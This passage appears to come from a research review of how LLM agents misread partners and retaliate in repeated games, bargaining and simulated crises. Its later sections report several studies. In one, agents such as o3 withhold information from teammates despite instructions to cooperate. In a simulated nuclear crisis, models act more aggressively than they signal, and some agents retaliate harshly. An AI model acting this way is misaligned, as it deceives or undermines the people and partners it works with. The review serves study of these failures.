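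In a further experiment of 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, the researchers put both agents' projects into both agents' instructions from the start. Incompatible beliefs fell from 37.5 percent of rounds to 1.0 percent, while abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8 to 13.8 percent. Better information about the partner therefore removed nearly all the confusion about who needed what, but did little to make agents keep their agreements.

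Agents in the main experiment also volunteered details of their projects in more than half of the rounds, so their partners did not always lack this information. Yao and colleagues suggest that a model may give more weight to a fact in its instructions than to the same fact in a partner's message. If so, an agent can receive a correct explanation and still act on its earlier, wrong belief.

### Summaries, long records and drifting beliefs

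The bargaining agents could see their whole conversation. Agents that work together for weeks often can't, because the record grows longer than the model can read at once, so they rely on notes and summaries. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* describes several ways such a memory can go wrong, but doesn't give rates for them. A summary may be too general, leave out a crucial detail or distort what happened. An agent that merges two notes may overlook a small but important difference between them. A search of the memory may return something that is out of date or only looks relevant. The survey calls cases where an agent relies on such material without checking it "memorization hallucinations".

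Suppose the agent in the computing pool correctly takes "I'll hold back this round" as an offer and writes in its notes, "Partner said it would hold back." The note is accurate, but it omits the agent's own request for more hours, which made the meaning clear. Ten rounds later, the agent reads the note and concludes that its partner once refused to contribute. If it then merges this note with another about a round in which the pool ran dry, it may record that its partner caused a shortage, although no message described this.

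When an agent's note on a message is correct but too short, the effect is much like that of a channel fault, except that the reader left out part of the message. An investigator who compared only the sent and received messages would find nothing wrong, so they would also need to check the notes.

Keeping the full transcript avoids this loss, but the agent may still give parts of it too much or too little weight. The survey notes that agents with very long inputs may rely too heavily on the most recent text. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for such effects inside three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B). In their main set of games, a model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent with fixed habits, and its prompt contained every past move. They then trained probes, simple statistical models used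 to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity.

After 15 rounds, probes of Llama 3.1 70B recovered the opponent's first and latest moves most easily and moves from the middle of the game least easily. If agents treat messages the same way, a reassurance in the middle of a long exchange may influence them less than a hostile-looking remark at the beginning or the end. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment used moves rather than messages.

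Sobotka and colleagues also tested whether the models revised their beliefs about the opponent as much as the evidence warranted. Suppose that a partner is either reliable and cooperates 80 percent of the time, or unreliable and cooperates 40 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, seeing it cooperate should double the odds that it is reliable, since 0.8/0.4 = 2. Seeing it defect should cut those odds to a third, since 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. In general, for two types z and z′ that choose action a with probabilities π(a|z) and π(a|z′):

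change in log odds = log [π(a|z) / π(a|z′)]

In the first rounds, the beliefs that the probes recovered changed by roughly the right amount. As the games went on, the correlation between these changes and those required by Bayes' rule fell, dropping to less than half its initial value by round 10. The changes also became too small. A model that changes its log-odds by only half the correct amount would multiply the odds by about 1.4 after a cooperative move that should double them. Such an agent needs far more friendly evidence to recover from misjudging its partner early. However, small changes could also protect a partner with a good reputation, because a single misread message late in the game would do it less harm.

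One of the other games, The Chameleon, is closer to conversation. Each player gives a one-word clue about a secret word, and the group tries to identify the one player who doesn't know it. In this game, the correlation had fallen by more than half by the third turn.

Agents do not reliably report their own beliefs. In four of the five tests, the models' stated beliefs were less accurate than those the probes recovered. The models' actions often followed neither set of beliefs. In the two-action games, the best response to the recovered belief would have earned more than the model's actual play about 95 percent of the time. An agent may therefore have accurate information about a friendly partner and still respond badly.

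These results need some caution because a probe can find information that the model never uses. When the researchers pushed a model's internal activity toward a different belief about its opponent, its choices moved in the expected direction in around 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. So the beliefs influence the model's choices, but only weakly.

### How common misreading is

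None of these experiments counts misread messages. The closest thing to a count is in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which studied groups of agents debating questions in medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other fields. Most groups had three, five or seven members. In most tasks, the agents answered independently, then read one another's answers and explanations and revised their own, for up to five rounds.

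The groups got 3,543 of 7,300 tasks wrong. The researchers built a classification of failures from the 3,211 failed debates that went beyond the first round. One category, "interpretation mismatch between agents", covers cases where agents differed in how they understood the task, the question, its terms or the kind of answer required. It appeared in 98 of the 3,211 debates, or about 3 percent.

The 3 percent is a share of failed debates that lasted more than one round, not of all debates or of individual messages. Five agents who debate for five rounds write 25 answers. If mismatches were spread randomly across answers, 3 percent of debates would correspond to only about 0.12 percent of answers. A debate could also have several labels, so a mismatch didn't necessarily cause the group to fail.

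The figure could be too high or too low as an estimate of misreading. The label would apply to two agents that understood a question differently even if neither had misread the other, and it would not cover a misreading that left no sign in the transcript. Agents misunderstood the question itself in 351 of the failed debates, more than three times as many as had a mismatch between agents, and some of those misunderstandings may well have passed from one agent to another without visible disagreement.

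The number of communication errors found also depends heavily on how researchers look for them. Pitre and colleagues found errors of some kind in 34.6 percent of 500 successful debates, against 18.4 percent of failed debates on similar tasks. For the failed debates, they had asked what went wrong. For the successful ones, they asked a language model to list any error it could find, without telling it the outcome, and it reported many minor ones. The higher rate in successful debates is therefore not good evidence that poor communication helps.

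The study also reports that teams of different models had more communication failures than single-model teams. This would fit the results from Cat & Dog, where different models adopted different conventions, but the whole difference could be due to the questions the teams were given. According to an appendix, the two kinds of team worked on different sets of questions, so the researchers do not compare them in their controlled analysis.

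Mixed pairs don't always do worse. In the bargaining game, when goals conflicted most, pairs of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 mini overdrew the pool in 10.6 percent of rounds, compared with 30.0 percent for pairs of Claude agents and 22.7 percent for pairs of GPT-5 mini agents. This may be because the bargaining agents could talk before they acted, whereas the players in Cat & Dog had only a light, but neither study tests this explanation.

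The 3 percent figure doesn't transfer directly to games with conflicting interests. The debating agents all wanted the correct answer and couldn't gain at one another's expense, so they had little reason to suspect one another's motives. They were also all open-weight models, many with only 3 to 14 billion parameters, and larger models might make fewer such mistakes. But an agent that bargains over a shared pool has to interpret offers, promises and threats as well as explanations, which gives it more to get wrong. The finding that 21.4 percent of bargaining rounds involved incompatible beliefs comes from a setting closer to this, but it includes rounds in which an agent simply didn't know what its partner needed.

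## How a misreading leads to retaliation

Suppose that in the computing pool the reader takes "I'll hold back this round" to mean that the partner will contribute only 6 hours, when the partner meant that it would draw only 6. The reader concludes that the partner is taking advantage of it and contributes 6 hours instead of 10. The partner contributes 10 as usual and draws 6 as promised, which leaves 10 hours for the reader. To the partner, this looks worse than an ordinary defection, because it gave up 4 hours as a favour in the same round that the reader contributed 4 hours less. In the next round, the partner contributes only 6.

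### The links in the chain

This quarrel took five steps, and any of them could have gone differently:

| Step | In the pool | What would break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The reader takes an offer to draw less for a plan to pay less | It notices the other meaning, or asks |
| Attribution | It decides that the partner wants to gain at its expense | It thinks of an innocent reason, or doubts its own reading |
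| Action | It cuts its own payment | It forgives, or waits to see what the partner pays |
| The partner's view | The partner sees a cut that it did nothing to provoke | The reader explains the cut, or the partner suspects a misunderstanding |
| Answer | The partner cuts its payment too | It forgives the cut |

Reading and attribution are separate steps because a reader can misread an offer and still be right about the partner's motive. For example, it might expect a smaller payment and assume that the partner is simply short of hours. A reader that understands the offer but wrongly disbelieves it first goes wrong at attribution.

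If the reader can see contributions, it soon learns that its partner contributed the full 10 hours, but the retaliation may continue anyway. Suppose each agent copies the other's last contribution. In the next round the reader goes back to 10 hours while the partner drops to 6, and they keep alternating, as two tit-for-tat players do after a single error. Waiting a round would have helped more, because the reader was reacting to a cut it only expected and would have seen that the partner still contributed in full.

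Most of the relevant experiments start at the second step. A person or a simple program sees a defection, or a smaller gift than the partner intended, and has to decide how to respond. No player is a language model or misreads a message, so the results are evidence about attribution, action and answer, but not about reading.

### Did the partner mean it?

A reader that perceives a defection has two explanations to weigh. Either the partner meant to defect, or it meant to cooperate and something went wrong. Let p be the probability, before the reader sees anything, that the partner means to cooperate. Let e be the probability that the reader perceives the opposite of what the partner meant. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the partner meant well despite the perceived defection is:

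pe / (pe + (1 − p)(1 − e))

Suppose the reader misreads 10 percent of messages (e = 0.1) and 95 percent of its partner's messages are friendly (p = 0.95). Out of 1,000 messages, 950 are friendly, and the reader mistakes 95 of them for hostile ones. The other 50 are hostile, and it recognises 45 of them. It therefore perceives 140 hostile messages, of which 95, or 68 percent, were friendly, so it should probably forgive. If p is 0.85 instead, it perceives 220 hostile messages, of which only 85, or 39 percent, were friendly. A message that seems hostile from this slightly less trusted partner is more likely to be a deliberate defection than a misreading.

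| Prior trust in the partner (p) | Error rate the reader assumes (e) | Probability that the partner meant well | More likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.68 | error |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.39 | hostility |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.16 | hostility |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | hostility |

An error is the more likely explanation when p is greater than 1 − e. With an error rate of 10 percent, the reader therefore needs to be more than 90 percent confident in its partner beforehand. An error probability of one half isn't always the right threshold for deciding whether to retaliate, because the payoffs determine how much the reader loses by forgiving a real defector or punishing a cooperative partner.

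The last row describes a reader that never doubts its own reading, so e is zero. It therefore gives no chance that the partner meant well, however good the partner's record, unless it was already completely certain of the partner. Some of the agents in Cat & Dog came close to this when they assumed their own convention was the natural one. A reader that underestimates its error rate has a milder version of the same problem. If it misreads one message in ten but assumes it misreads one in a hundred, it will blame a partner it trusts at 95 percent when it should forgive.

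The formula assumes that a reader is as likely to miss hostility as to imagine it. This assumption has little effect on the result, which depends mainly on how often the reader mistakes friendly messages for hostile ones. If the reader recognised every hostile message, the 68 percent in the first example would fall only to 66 percent.

A second hostile message lowers the probability that the partner meant well much more than the first did. If the partner's intentions stay the same and the two errors are independent, the 68 percent becomes the new p, and the probability falls to 19 percent. A sensible reader would therefore forgive a well-trusted partner once and retaliate the second time.

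### When both sides infer intentions

Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built programs that infer their partner's intention in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs. Chance reversed each player's intended move with probability e, and both players saw the resulting moves but not each other's intentions. Each program also learned during the game how its partner's intentions depended on the previous round. It chose its moves partly for their payoff and partly for what they would reveal about the partner, an approach taken from active inference, a theory in neuroscience.

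For a single observed defection, the programs' condition for forgiveness is the one above: p must be greater than 1 − e. Here p is what a program has learned about how often its partner goes on cooperating after a round in which both meant to cooperate. Mahadew and Shock paired each program with a copy of itself for 5,000 rounds, repeated this 30 times at each error rate, and read off p after 500 rounds:

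| Error rate | p the programs had learned | p needed to forgive | Rounds of mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.954 | 0.95 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.907 | 0.90 | 60% |
| 15% | 0.761 | 0.85 | 25% |

If trust (p) stayed the same, more noise would make the programs more forgiving, because a defection would be more likely to be an accident. But noise also reduced trust. As noise rose from 10 to 15 percent, trust fell much faster than the level needed for forgiveness, and cooperation collapsed.

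A random error doesn't change what either program intends. Retaliation starts when one program mistakes an accident for a deliberate defection by its partner and decides to defect. The partner correctly recognises this defection as hostile and retaliates. The first program then sees a real defection, which lowers its trust further. Mutual cooperation is then hard to restore. At 5 percent noise, a program that had just meant to defect against a cooperative partner put the chance of that partner cooperating next at 45 percent, far below the 95 percent that forgiveness required.

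The programs planned five rounds ahead, so they could weigh several moves together. The researchers calculated that they were still very good at telling accidents from hostility at 15 percent noise. A partner that always meant to cooperate would appear to defect at most twice in five rounds 97 percent of the time, while one that always meant to defect would do so only 3 percent of the time. Cooperation collapsed anyway because by then the partner often really was hostile. A program that mistakes its partner for hostile can make it hostile, and better judgement afterwards doesn't undo this.

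Mahadew and Shock compared these programs with simpler ones that took every move at face value. The simpler programs cooperated less at 5 percent noise, but their cooperation declined gradually as noise rose. In shorter runs used for tuning, they cooperated more at 15 percent noise, with 46 percent mutual cooperation against 37. The researchers also report no sudden collapse when their intention-inferring program played tit for tat, whose rule never changes. In the tuning runs, cooperation with tit for tat still fell from 82 percent to 63 and then 38 as noise rose from 5 to 10 to 15 percent. By those figures, a partner with a fixed rule made the decline smoother but left cooperation about as low at 15 percent noise.

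The programs cooperated much more when they revised their beliefs slowly. In tuning runs at 10 percent noise, pairs that updated every 50 rounds cooperated 74 percent of the time, while pairs that updated every 5 rounds cooperated 17 percent of the time. A few accidents close together can badly mislead a program that learns too fast. The payoffs also mattered, since cooperation did not collapse sharply with either kind of program in a game where mutual cooperation pays more than exploiting a cooperative partner.

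The 10 to 15 percent threshold should not be applied to language-model agents. The programs it comes from are not language models. They have only two moves, their only errors are in carrying out those moves, and both sides see the move that results. They also have access to the true error rate, whereas an agent that reads messages has to estimate how often it misreads them, if it accounts for misreading at all.

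### Why contrition can fail

Contrite tit for tat lets a player acknowledge a mistake, which the mutual-inference programs could not do, as long as the player knows that it erred. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, define the strategy using each player's standing. Cooperating always puts a player in good standing. Defecting puts it in bad standing, unless it was in good standing and its partner was not, because the defection then counts as fair punishment. A contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is in bad standing.

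Contrite tit for tat repairs an implementation error in two rounds. If A defects by mistake, it loses its good standing. In the next round, A cooperates and B defects to punish it, which leaves B's standing intact. Both are then in good standing and cooperate again. Contrite tit for tat or a close variant took over in 79 of 100 simulations of evolving populations that began with players who always defected. These simulations included only implementation errors and set the payoff for exploiting a partner at 5.5, a little higher than usual.

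Now suppose that A cooperates in round 2 but B perceives a defection:

| Round | A | B | What A believes | What B believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | both are in good standing | A defected without cause |
| 3 | cooperates | **defects** | B defected without cause | its own defection was fair |
| 4 | **defects** | cooperates | its own defection was fair | A defected without cause |
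| 5 | cooperates | **defects** | B defected without cause | its own defection was fair |

The pattern repeats because each player, though willing to make amends, thinks the other defected first. Each averages 2.5 points a round, as with plain tit for tat.

Contrition could still work if the player that made the mistake found out in time. In the pool, the reader might see the partner's full payment and realise that its own cut was unprovoked. Under the rules of standing, it would then accept one round of retaliation without retaliating in turn, and the conflict would end. But many readers never get such evidence.

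Pavlov recovers from a perception error without either player discovering it. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. After B's mistake in round 2, B defects in round 3, both defect in round 4, and both cooperate again in round 5. The rule doesn't depend on who was to blame, so both players respond to the mutual defection in round 4 by cooperating, whatever they think led to it. Pavlov's weakness is that it also cooperates every second round with a partner that always defects. Boerlijst and colleagues propose a more cautious version, Prudent Pavlov, which waits for two rounds of mutual defection before it cooperates again. It also recovers from perception errors, and a constant defector can exploit it only every third round.

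### How people respond to unintended harm

People don't follow fixed rules like these, so experiments are needed to show whether accidents lead them to retaliate. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, had people play 53 rounds of a giving game. Each round, both players had 10 coins and chose how many to give each other. A coin was worth twice as much to the player who received it, so the pair earned the most if both gave everything, but each player earned more by keeping their own coins.

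The participants thought they were playing another person, but the partner was a program that opened by giving 6 coins. It then gave either exactly what it had last received (tit for tat) or one coin more. In some groups, the computer took two coins out of a gift in 8 of the 53 rounds, cutting the participant's gifts, the partner's gifts or both in turn. The researchers told these participants in advance that this would sometimes happen. The giver would know about the cut, but the recipient would not.

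Among the 184 people in the analysis, the average number of coins that participants meant to give was:

| Partner | No noise | Noise in both players' gifts | Noise in the participant's gifts | Noise in the partner's gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 7.63 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 4.60 |
| One coin more | 6.77 | 6.81 | 6.57 | 6.30 |

Noise cut giving by about a third with a tit-for-tat partner but made no significant difference with the generous partner. Participants also rated the tit-for-tat partner as less kind and generous when there was noise, while their opinion of the generous partner barely changed. The researchers collected these ratings after the game, so they can't show whether a worse opinion of the partner caused people to give less or the other way round.

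People gave less even when the computer altered only their own gifts. They knew that the partner's gifts were always deliberate, and could work out that a smaller gift was probably a response to an accident the partner couldn't see. Their giving still declined, which suggests that people may retaliate, or simply match what they receive, without first attributing ill will, the second step in the chain.

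Noise slowed the growth of cooperation but did not set off a downward spiral. Averaged over both kinds of partner, people without noise increased their giving from 4.5 coins in the first few rounds to 8.3 in the last few. When the computer cut their partner's gifts, the increase was from 4.5 to 6.0.

Averaged over all conditions, the two players together earned more per round when the partner gave the extra coin (16.77 guilders, against 15.58), but the gain went mostly to the participants, since the generous partner earned about the same as the strict one. Van Lange and colleagues also expect generosity to fail against competitive people, who would exploit it, and when errors are so frequent that people can no longer recognize good intentions. In an earlier experiment, they had the computer add coins as often as it took them away. Noise again reduced cooperation with tit for tat, but people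 did not give significantly more to the generous partner than to the strict one.

If people reason even roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, their prior trust in a partner should matter a great deal. Reinders Folmer, Wildschut and colleagues (2017), in *Coping with noise in social dilemmas*, tested something close to this with 294 students in Amsterdam. Half played the giving game for themselves. The others thought they were representing their university's team against a team from another university, which tends to make people more suspicious. The partner was always a tit-for-tat program. In the groups with noise, the computer took three coins from a gift in every fourth round, alternating between the players.

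Representatives gave 6.15 coins on average without noise and 4.96 with it. Individuals gave 6.13 and 5.81, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence that noise affected representatives more than individuals fell just short of the usual standard of significance, with a p-value of 0.058. The evidence was stronger for the rounds straight after the computer had cut the partner's gift, when representatives gave 4.29 coins, compared with 6.15 in the same rounds without noise, and individuals gave 5.39, compared with 6.07. The two groups did not differ reliably in how they responded after the computer had cut their own gifts.

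This fits the idea that distrust makes people read accidents as hostility. Representatives had a worse opinion of their partner, and a good opinion was associated with more giving only when there was noise. But the difference in opinion was only about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and the researchers again measured it after the game. Oddly, noise hardly affected individuals here, though it reduced giving by a third in the earlier experiment, where accidents were smaller and less frequent. The size of the effect evidently depends on details that neither study identifies.

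A more direct test is to remove the need for attribution and see whether cooperation recovers. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, did this with real pairs of people playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another, and each intended move had a 1/8 chance of being reversed. In one version, players saw both what their partner had done and what it had meant to do. In another they saw only the move, and in a third there were no errors. Cooperating gave the partner either 1.5 times or 4 times what it cost. In the last four games of each session, people cooperated this often:

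| Benefit of cooperation | Errors, intentions shown | No errors | Errors, intentions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the cost | 60% | 49% | 32% |
| 4 times the cost | 75% | 78% | 59% |

Showing people what their partner had intended brought cooperation back to roughly the level reached without errors. When a partner's last move differed from the intended one, people's next move matched the intended one 82 percent of the time. The experiment included 338 people, but 210 of the 254 in the comparison groups came from an earlier experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

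When intentions were hidden, many people allowed for the possibility that a partner's defection was unintended. With the higher benefit from cooperation, an estimated 81 percent of those using cooperative strategies waited for more than one defection before retaliating, compared with 59 percent when intentions were visible. Waiting is roughly the right response to a trusted partner under Bayes' rule. With the lower benefit, forgiving a real defector means losing more relative to what cooperation brings, and only 31 percent waited.

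The players who saw intentions saw the real ones, because the computer recorded each choice before chance could alter it. An agent that receives a message saying "I meant to cooperate" cannot be sure that the message is true. With the lower benefit, an estimated 15 percent of players used a strategy that counted accidental defections against a partner even though they could see that the partner had meant to cooperate. Rand and colleagues suggest that these players may have disliked falling behind, or may have feared that the partner would expect punishment and defect first.

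## Evidence on retaliation by language-model agents

Results from people and simple programs may not carry over to language models. No published experiment seems to follow a language-model agent from misreading a partner's message to retaliating because of it, although one may exist. Such an experiment would have to record what the writer meant, what the reader took it to mean and what both did next, then compare the results with games in which the reader understood the message. The available studies each cover only part of this sequence, and in most of them the trouble starts with something other than a misread message, such as a reversed move or an agent's own decision not to help.

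### Retaliation after a reversed move

Language models retaliate, sometimes harshly. Tirapongprasert and colleagues compared agents' intended moves with those of well-known strategies in prisoner's dilemma games where chance reversed 10 percent of moves. For agents that were told only to maximise their own payoff and could not exchange messages, the closest matches included Two Tits for Tat, which answers each defection with two. These agents returned to cooperating only 9 percent of the time after a round in which both players defected, though they were more forgiving when they could exchange messages. All the agents ran on Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model.

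*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes an agent that resumed cooperating more quickly. Two agents each chose a quantity, like firms selling the same product, and together they earned most if each chose 3.75. When the researchers forced one agent's quantity up to 5.625, the other chose 5. When they then forced it down to 2.5, the other returned to 3.75. The researchers interpret the 5 as punishment, because a reply of about 4.7 would have earned the agent slightly more. But 5 is also what two purely self-interested agents would each choose in this game, so the agent may simply have stopped cooperating.

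In both studies the agents saw a move that was actually hostile, so the results are evidence about how agents respond to hostility, not about whether they would misread a friendly message as hostile.

### Accidents in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) looked at how language models interpret acts that the other side did not intend. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal of what they intended and an action, which did not have to match the signal. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to full nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and each saw the other's signal only in the following turn, together with the action.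 A model therefore couldn't misread a signal and strike before it knew what its opponent had done.

The games included accidents. Once a side chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing its action with one that was one to three steps more severe. The chance was higher if the model had reported a high risk of miscalculation. The side that suffered the accident learned what had happened, but its opponent saw only the more severe action.

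Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, though the prompts invited the models to consider doing so. Payne reports that opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. After one accident on Claude's side, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed "a consistent escalation bias". Payne compares this with the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances.

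Payne supports this finding with quotations but does not count how often opponents considered or ignored the possibility of an accident. Suspicion was also often reasonable. In a second quotation, Gemini complains that Claude exceeded its stated intent in four of the last five turns. Even if every turn had a 15 percent chance of an accident, four or more accidents in five turns would happen only about 0.2 percent of the time, so Claude almost certainly meant at least some of those escalations. Across the whole tournament, a rough calculation from Payne's figures suggests that the models exceeded their signals by a clear margin about 105 times in some 650 decisions, and that accidents explain at most 46 of those cases. An opponent that always assumed these escalations were intentional would therefore have been right more often than not.

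The simulation also encouraged suspicion. Before the first move, one side's briefing described the other leader as unpredictable, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. During play, each model saw a record of its opponent's past signals and actions, which marked large gaps between the two as major escalations. The worst gaps stayed in view longer, under a heading that called them "significant past deceptions". An accident would presumably have been listed there too, since only the side that had the accident knew it was one. A model that called its opponent deceptive after an accident may just have been repeating the label.

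Another criticism is that accidents could only escalate the conflict, whereas a real reader can also mistake a threat for an offer. In two of the three cases in which a side launched a full nuclear war, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action, which an accident then escalated. Both accidents happened on the last turn of their games, so nobody could respond to them.

The games also don't show how much retaliation the accidents caused. The tournament had no games without the accident rule for comparison, and the side that took the more severe action gained territory, which was a reason to escalate regardless of what the opponent had meant. After 268 nuclear-level actions, both intended and accidental, the opponent de-escalated 25 percent of the time. The other responses may have included both retaliation and attempts to win.

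Although the setting encouraged suspicion, some models did not always assume hostility. Claude often deliberately acted more aggressively than it had signalled, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration" rather than hostile intent. On a scale that ran to 1,000, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by an average of 43 points, while Gemini overestimated it by 55 and Claude was nearly unbiased. In one crisis with Gemini, Claude wrote that both sides "may be misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning", and it de-escalated.

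### When models see malice

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found that a model can be slower than people to suspect bad motives. They used an earlier study's story about Stephan, an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers. Depending on the version, Stephan stays silent or reports it to the company, the regulator or a newspaper. In that study, 201 people explained in their own words why he acted as he did. Wu and Shi had Gemma 4 12B complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version.

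Depending on the version, 8.5 to 16.3 percent of the people's answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues, compared with at most 1 percent of the model's answers. When the researchers added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, the model named such a motive in 55 to 93 percent of its answers. With an irrelevant sentence about Stephan moving an armchair in his apartment instead, the figure was 0 to 7 percent.

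The model might have inferred malice without reporting it in its ratings. To check, Wu and Shi used a similar story about a doctor who learns of a colleague's false billing, and trained probes to detect motives in the model's internal activity. When the doctor reported the fraud within the clinic or to the authorities, the probes detected about as little intent to harm as the model's ratings expressed. Both measures rose when the story gave the doctor a grudge, so the model apparently inferred malice only when the story gave it a reason to. Four Claude models also attributed less intent to harm to a doctor who reported the fraud than people did, but Wu and Shi could not examine those models' internal activity.

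If agents behave the same way in games, a first misreading between partners on good terms might do little damage. In the computing pool, the reader would see nothing in the history to make its partner want to hurt it, and might look for an innocent explanation of "I'll hold back this round". The same words would be more dangerous after a quarrel, because a reader that has just cut its own payment knows its partner has a reason to resent it and can easily find a hostile explanation. This would fit Payne's results, since each of those games began with two sides already in conflict.

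But a whistleblowing story may be a poor guide to how a model plays a game. The model was judging a stranger who had done it no harm, while a player has its own payoff at stake. Reporting fraud is also admirable, which favours a generous reading. When Stephan stayed silent, the model was less generous, and all its answers mentioned self-interest, compared with 81 percent of the people's answers. Retaliation doesn't require a belief in malice, since the reader in the pool already has a reason to cut its payment if it thinks that its partner merely wants more hours for itself.

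### What a longer history does

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that agents often cooperate less when they can see more of their past rounds together, even though a longer record could help them put one bad round in perspective. They had copies of the same model play four games for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. The agents knew that another round was very likely. Across seven open-weight models, cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and held up in the other 10.

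Two models from the same family show how much the outcome varied. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a common fund:

| Past rounds visible | GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | GPT-OSS-120B, public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.1% | 100% | 75.4% |
| 5 | 36.2% | 100% | 50.4% |
| 20 | 16.7% | 100% | 13.1% |
| 80 | 20.6% | 100% | 4.0% |

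In the prisoner's dilemma, the smaller model's cooperation collapsed once it could see more than a few rounds, while the larger model's stayed steady. However, the larger model's cooperation collapsed in the public goods game.

A score of 100 percent also gives little evidence of whether a model forgives. Liu and colleagues introduced no errors, so two agents that always cooperated never had a defection to forgive. Gemma 3 12B, for instance, cooperated in every round of their prisoner's dilemma at every history length from 1 to 80. The same model rarely returned to cooperation after mutual defection when Tirapongprasert and colleagues reversed 10 percent of its moves. The two studies also gave different instructions, so noise may not fully explain the difference, but a model that always cooperates in a game without errors may still be quick to retaliate in a game with them.

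The decline may not have come from growing suspicion. Liu and colleagues counted words in the agents' written reasoning and found that words of distrust, such as "betray" and "risk", were about as common with long histories as with short ones. Words such as "trust" and "sustain" were less common with long histories, by 57 percent in GPT-OSS-20B. This suggests that agents with long histories planned less for cooperation but were no more inclined to accuse their partners. Word counts are a crude measure, though, since an agent can write about risk without suspecting anybody.

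The content of the record mattered more than its length. In a two-player trust game with 80 rounds visible, the researchers replaced all but the latest two rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, even though the prompt still showed 80 rounds. An agent that mistakes a friendly act for a defection adds a false defection to its own notes. Inserting one false defection into an otherwise friendly record would come closer to this kind of misreading, but nobody seems to have tested how much harm it does.

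Reasoning in writing often made the decline worse. In the game with the greatest difference, Llama 3.3 70B with 80 rounds of history cooperated in all rounds when it answered directly, and in 6.9 percent of rounds when it had to reason first. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents used the extra space to list past defections, which made it easier to justify defecting again. The kind of reasoning also mattered. After the researchers trained Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in the public goods game, its cooperation in the trust game rose from 35 to 100 percent with the longest history.

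### Failures without a misunderstanding

Agents can also fail to cooperate even when none of them has misread anything. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a setting in which agents lost nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information, and each needed four particular pieces to complete a task. A public directory listed who held what. An agent that sent a piece kept its own copy, and the instructions told all agents to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds by always asking, answering and submitting.

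The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software sent all the requests, the agents still had to decide whether to answer them. When software answered all the requests, the agents only had to ask for what they needed and submit finished tasks. The table gives the tasks completed as a share of the simple program's total:

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
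|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

The first three models did very well once they no longer had to rely on one another for answers, so they evidently knew how to ask for information and complete tasks. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models were withholding information. They also searched 8,807 of the private thoughts that agents from all eight models wrote each round. Phrases about withholding or bargaining appeared in 39.3 percent of o3's thoughts, 8.1 percent of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Claude Sonnet 4's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One of o3's plans was to "await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need". A small bonus for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output, which is consistent with o3 being able to help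 but seeing no reason to.

This is strong evidence against treating misreading as the default explanation when cooperation between agents breaks down. The requests named the items wanted, the directory showed who had them, and the agents' interests did not conflict, so there was little in the messages to misread. The bargaining games of Yao and colleagues support the same conclusion, since giving both agents full information removed nearly all the incompatible beliefs but hardly any of the broken agreements. If most breakdowns are like this, clearer messages will do little to prevent them. However, the directory experiment wasn't designed to study retaliation, and it doesn't show whether agents withheld information because others had ignored them.

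The case for deliberate choice is weaker than the private thoughts suggest, because an agent can choose deliberately on the basis of a misunderstanding. The printed instructions were to "transfer" information, and they did not state that the sender would keep a copy. An agent that thought it would lose whatever it sent had good reason to "retain what I need". The pieces it sent stayed on its own list, but it may not have noticed. Three explicit rules, to request what it needed, send what others asked for and submit finished tasks at once, raised o3's output by 83 percent. They raised GPT-5-mini's by 99 percent, more than the bonus did. The rules may have cleared up a misunderstanding of the job, or they may have only specified which choice to make.

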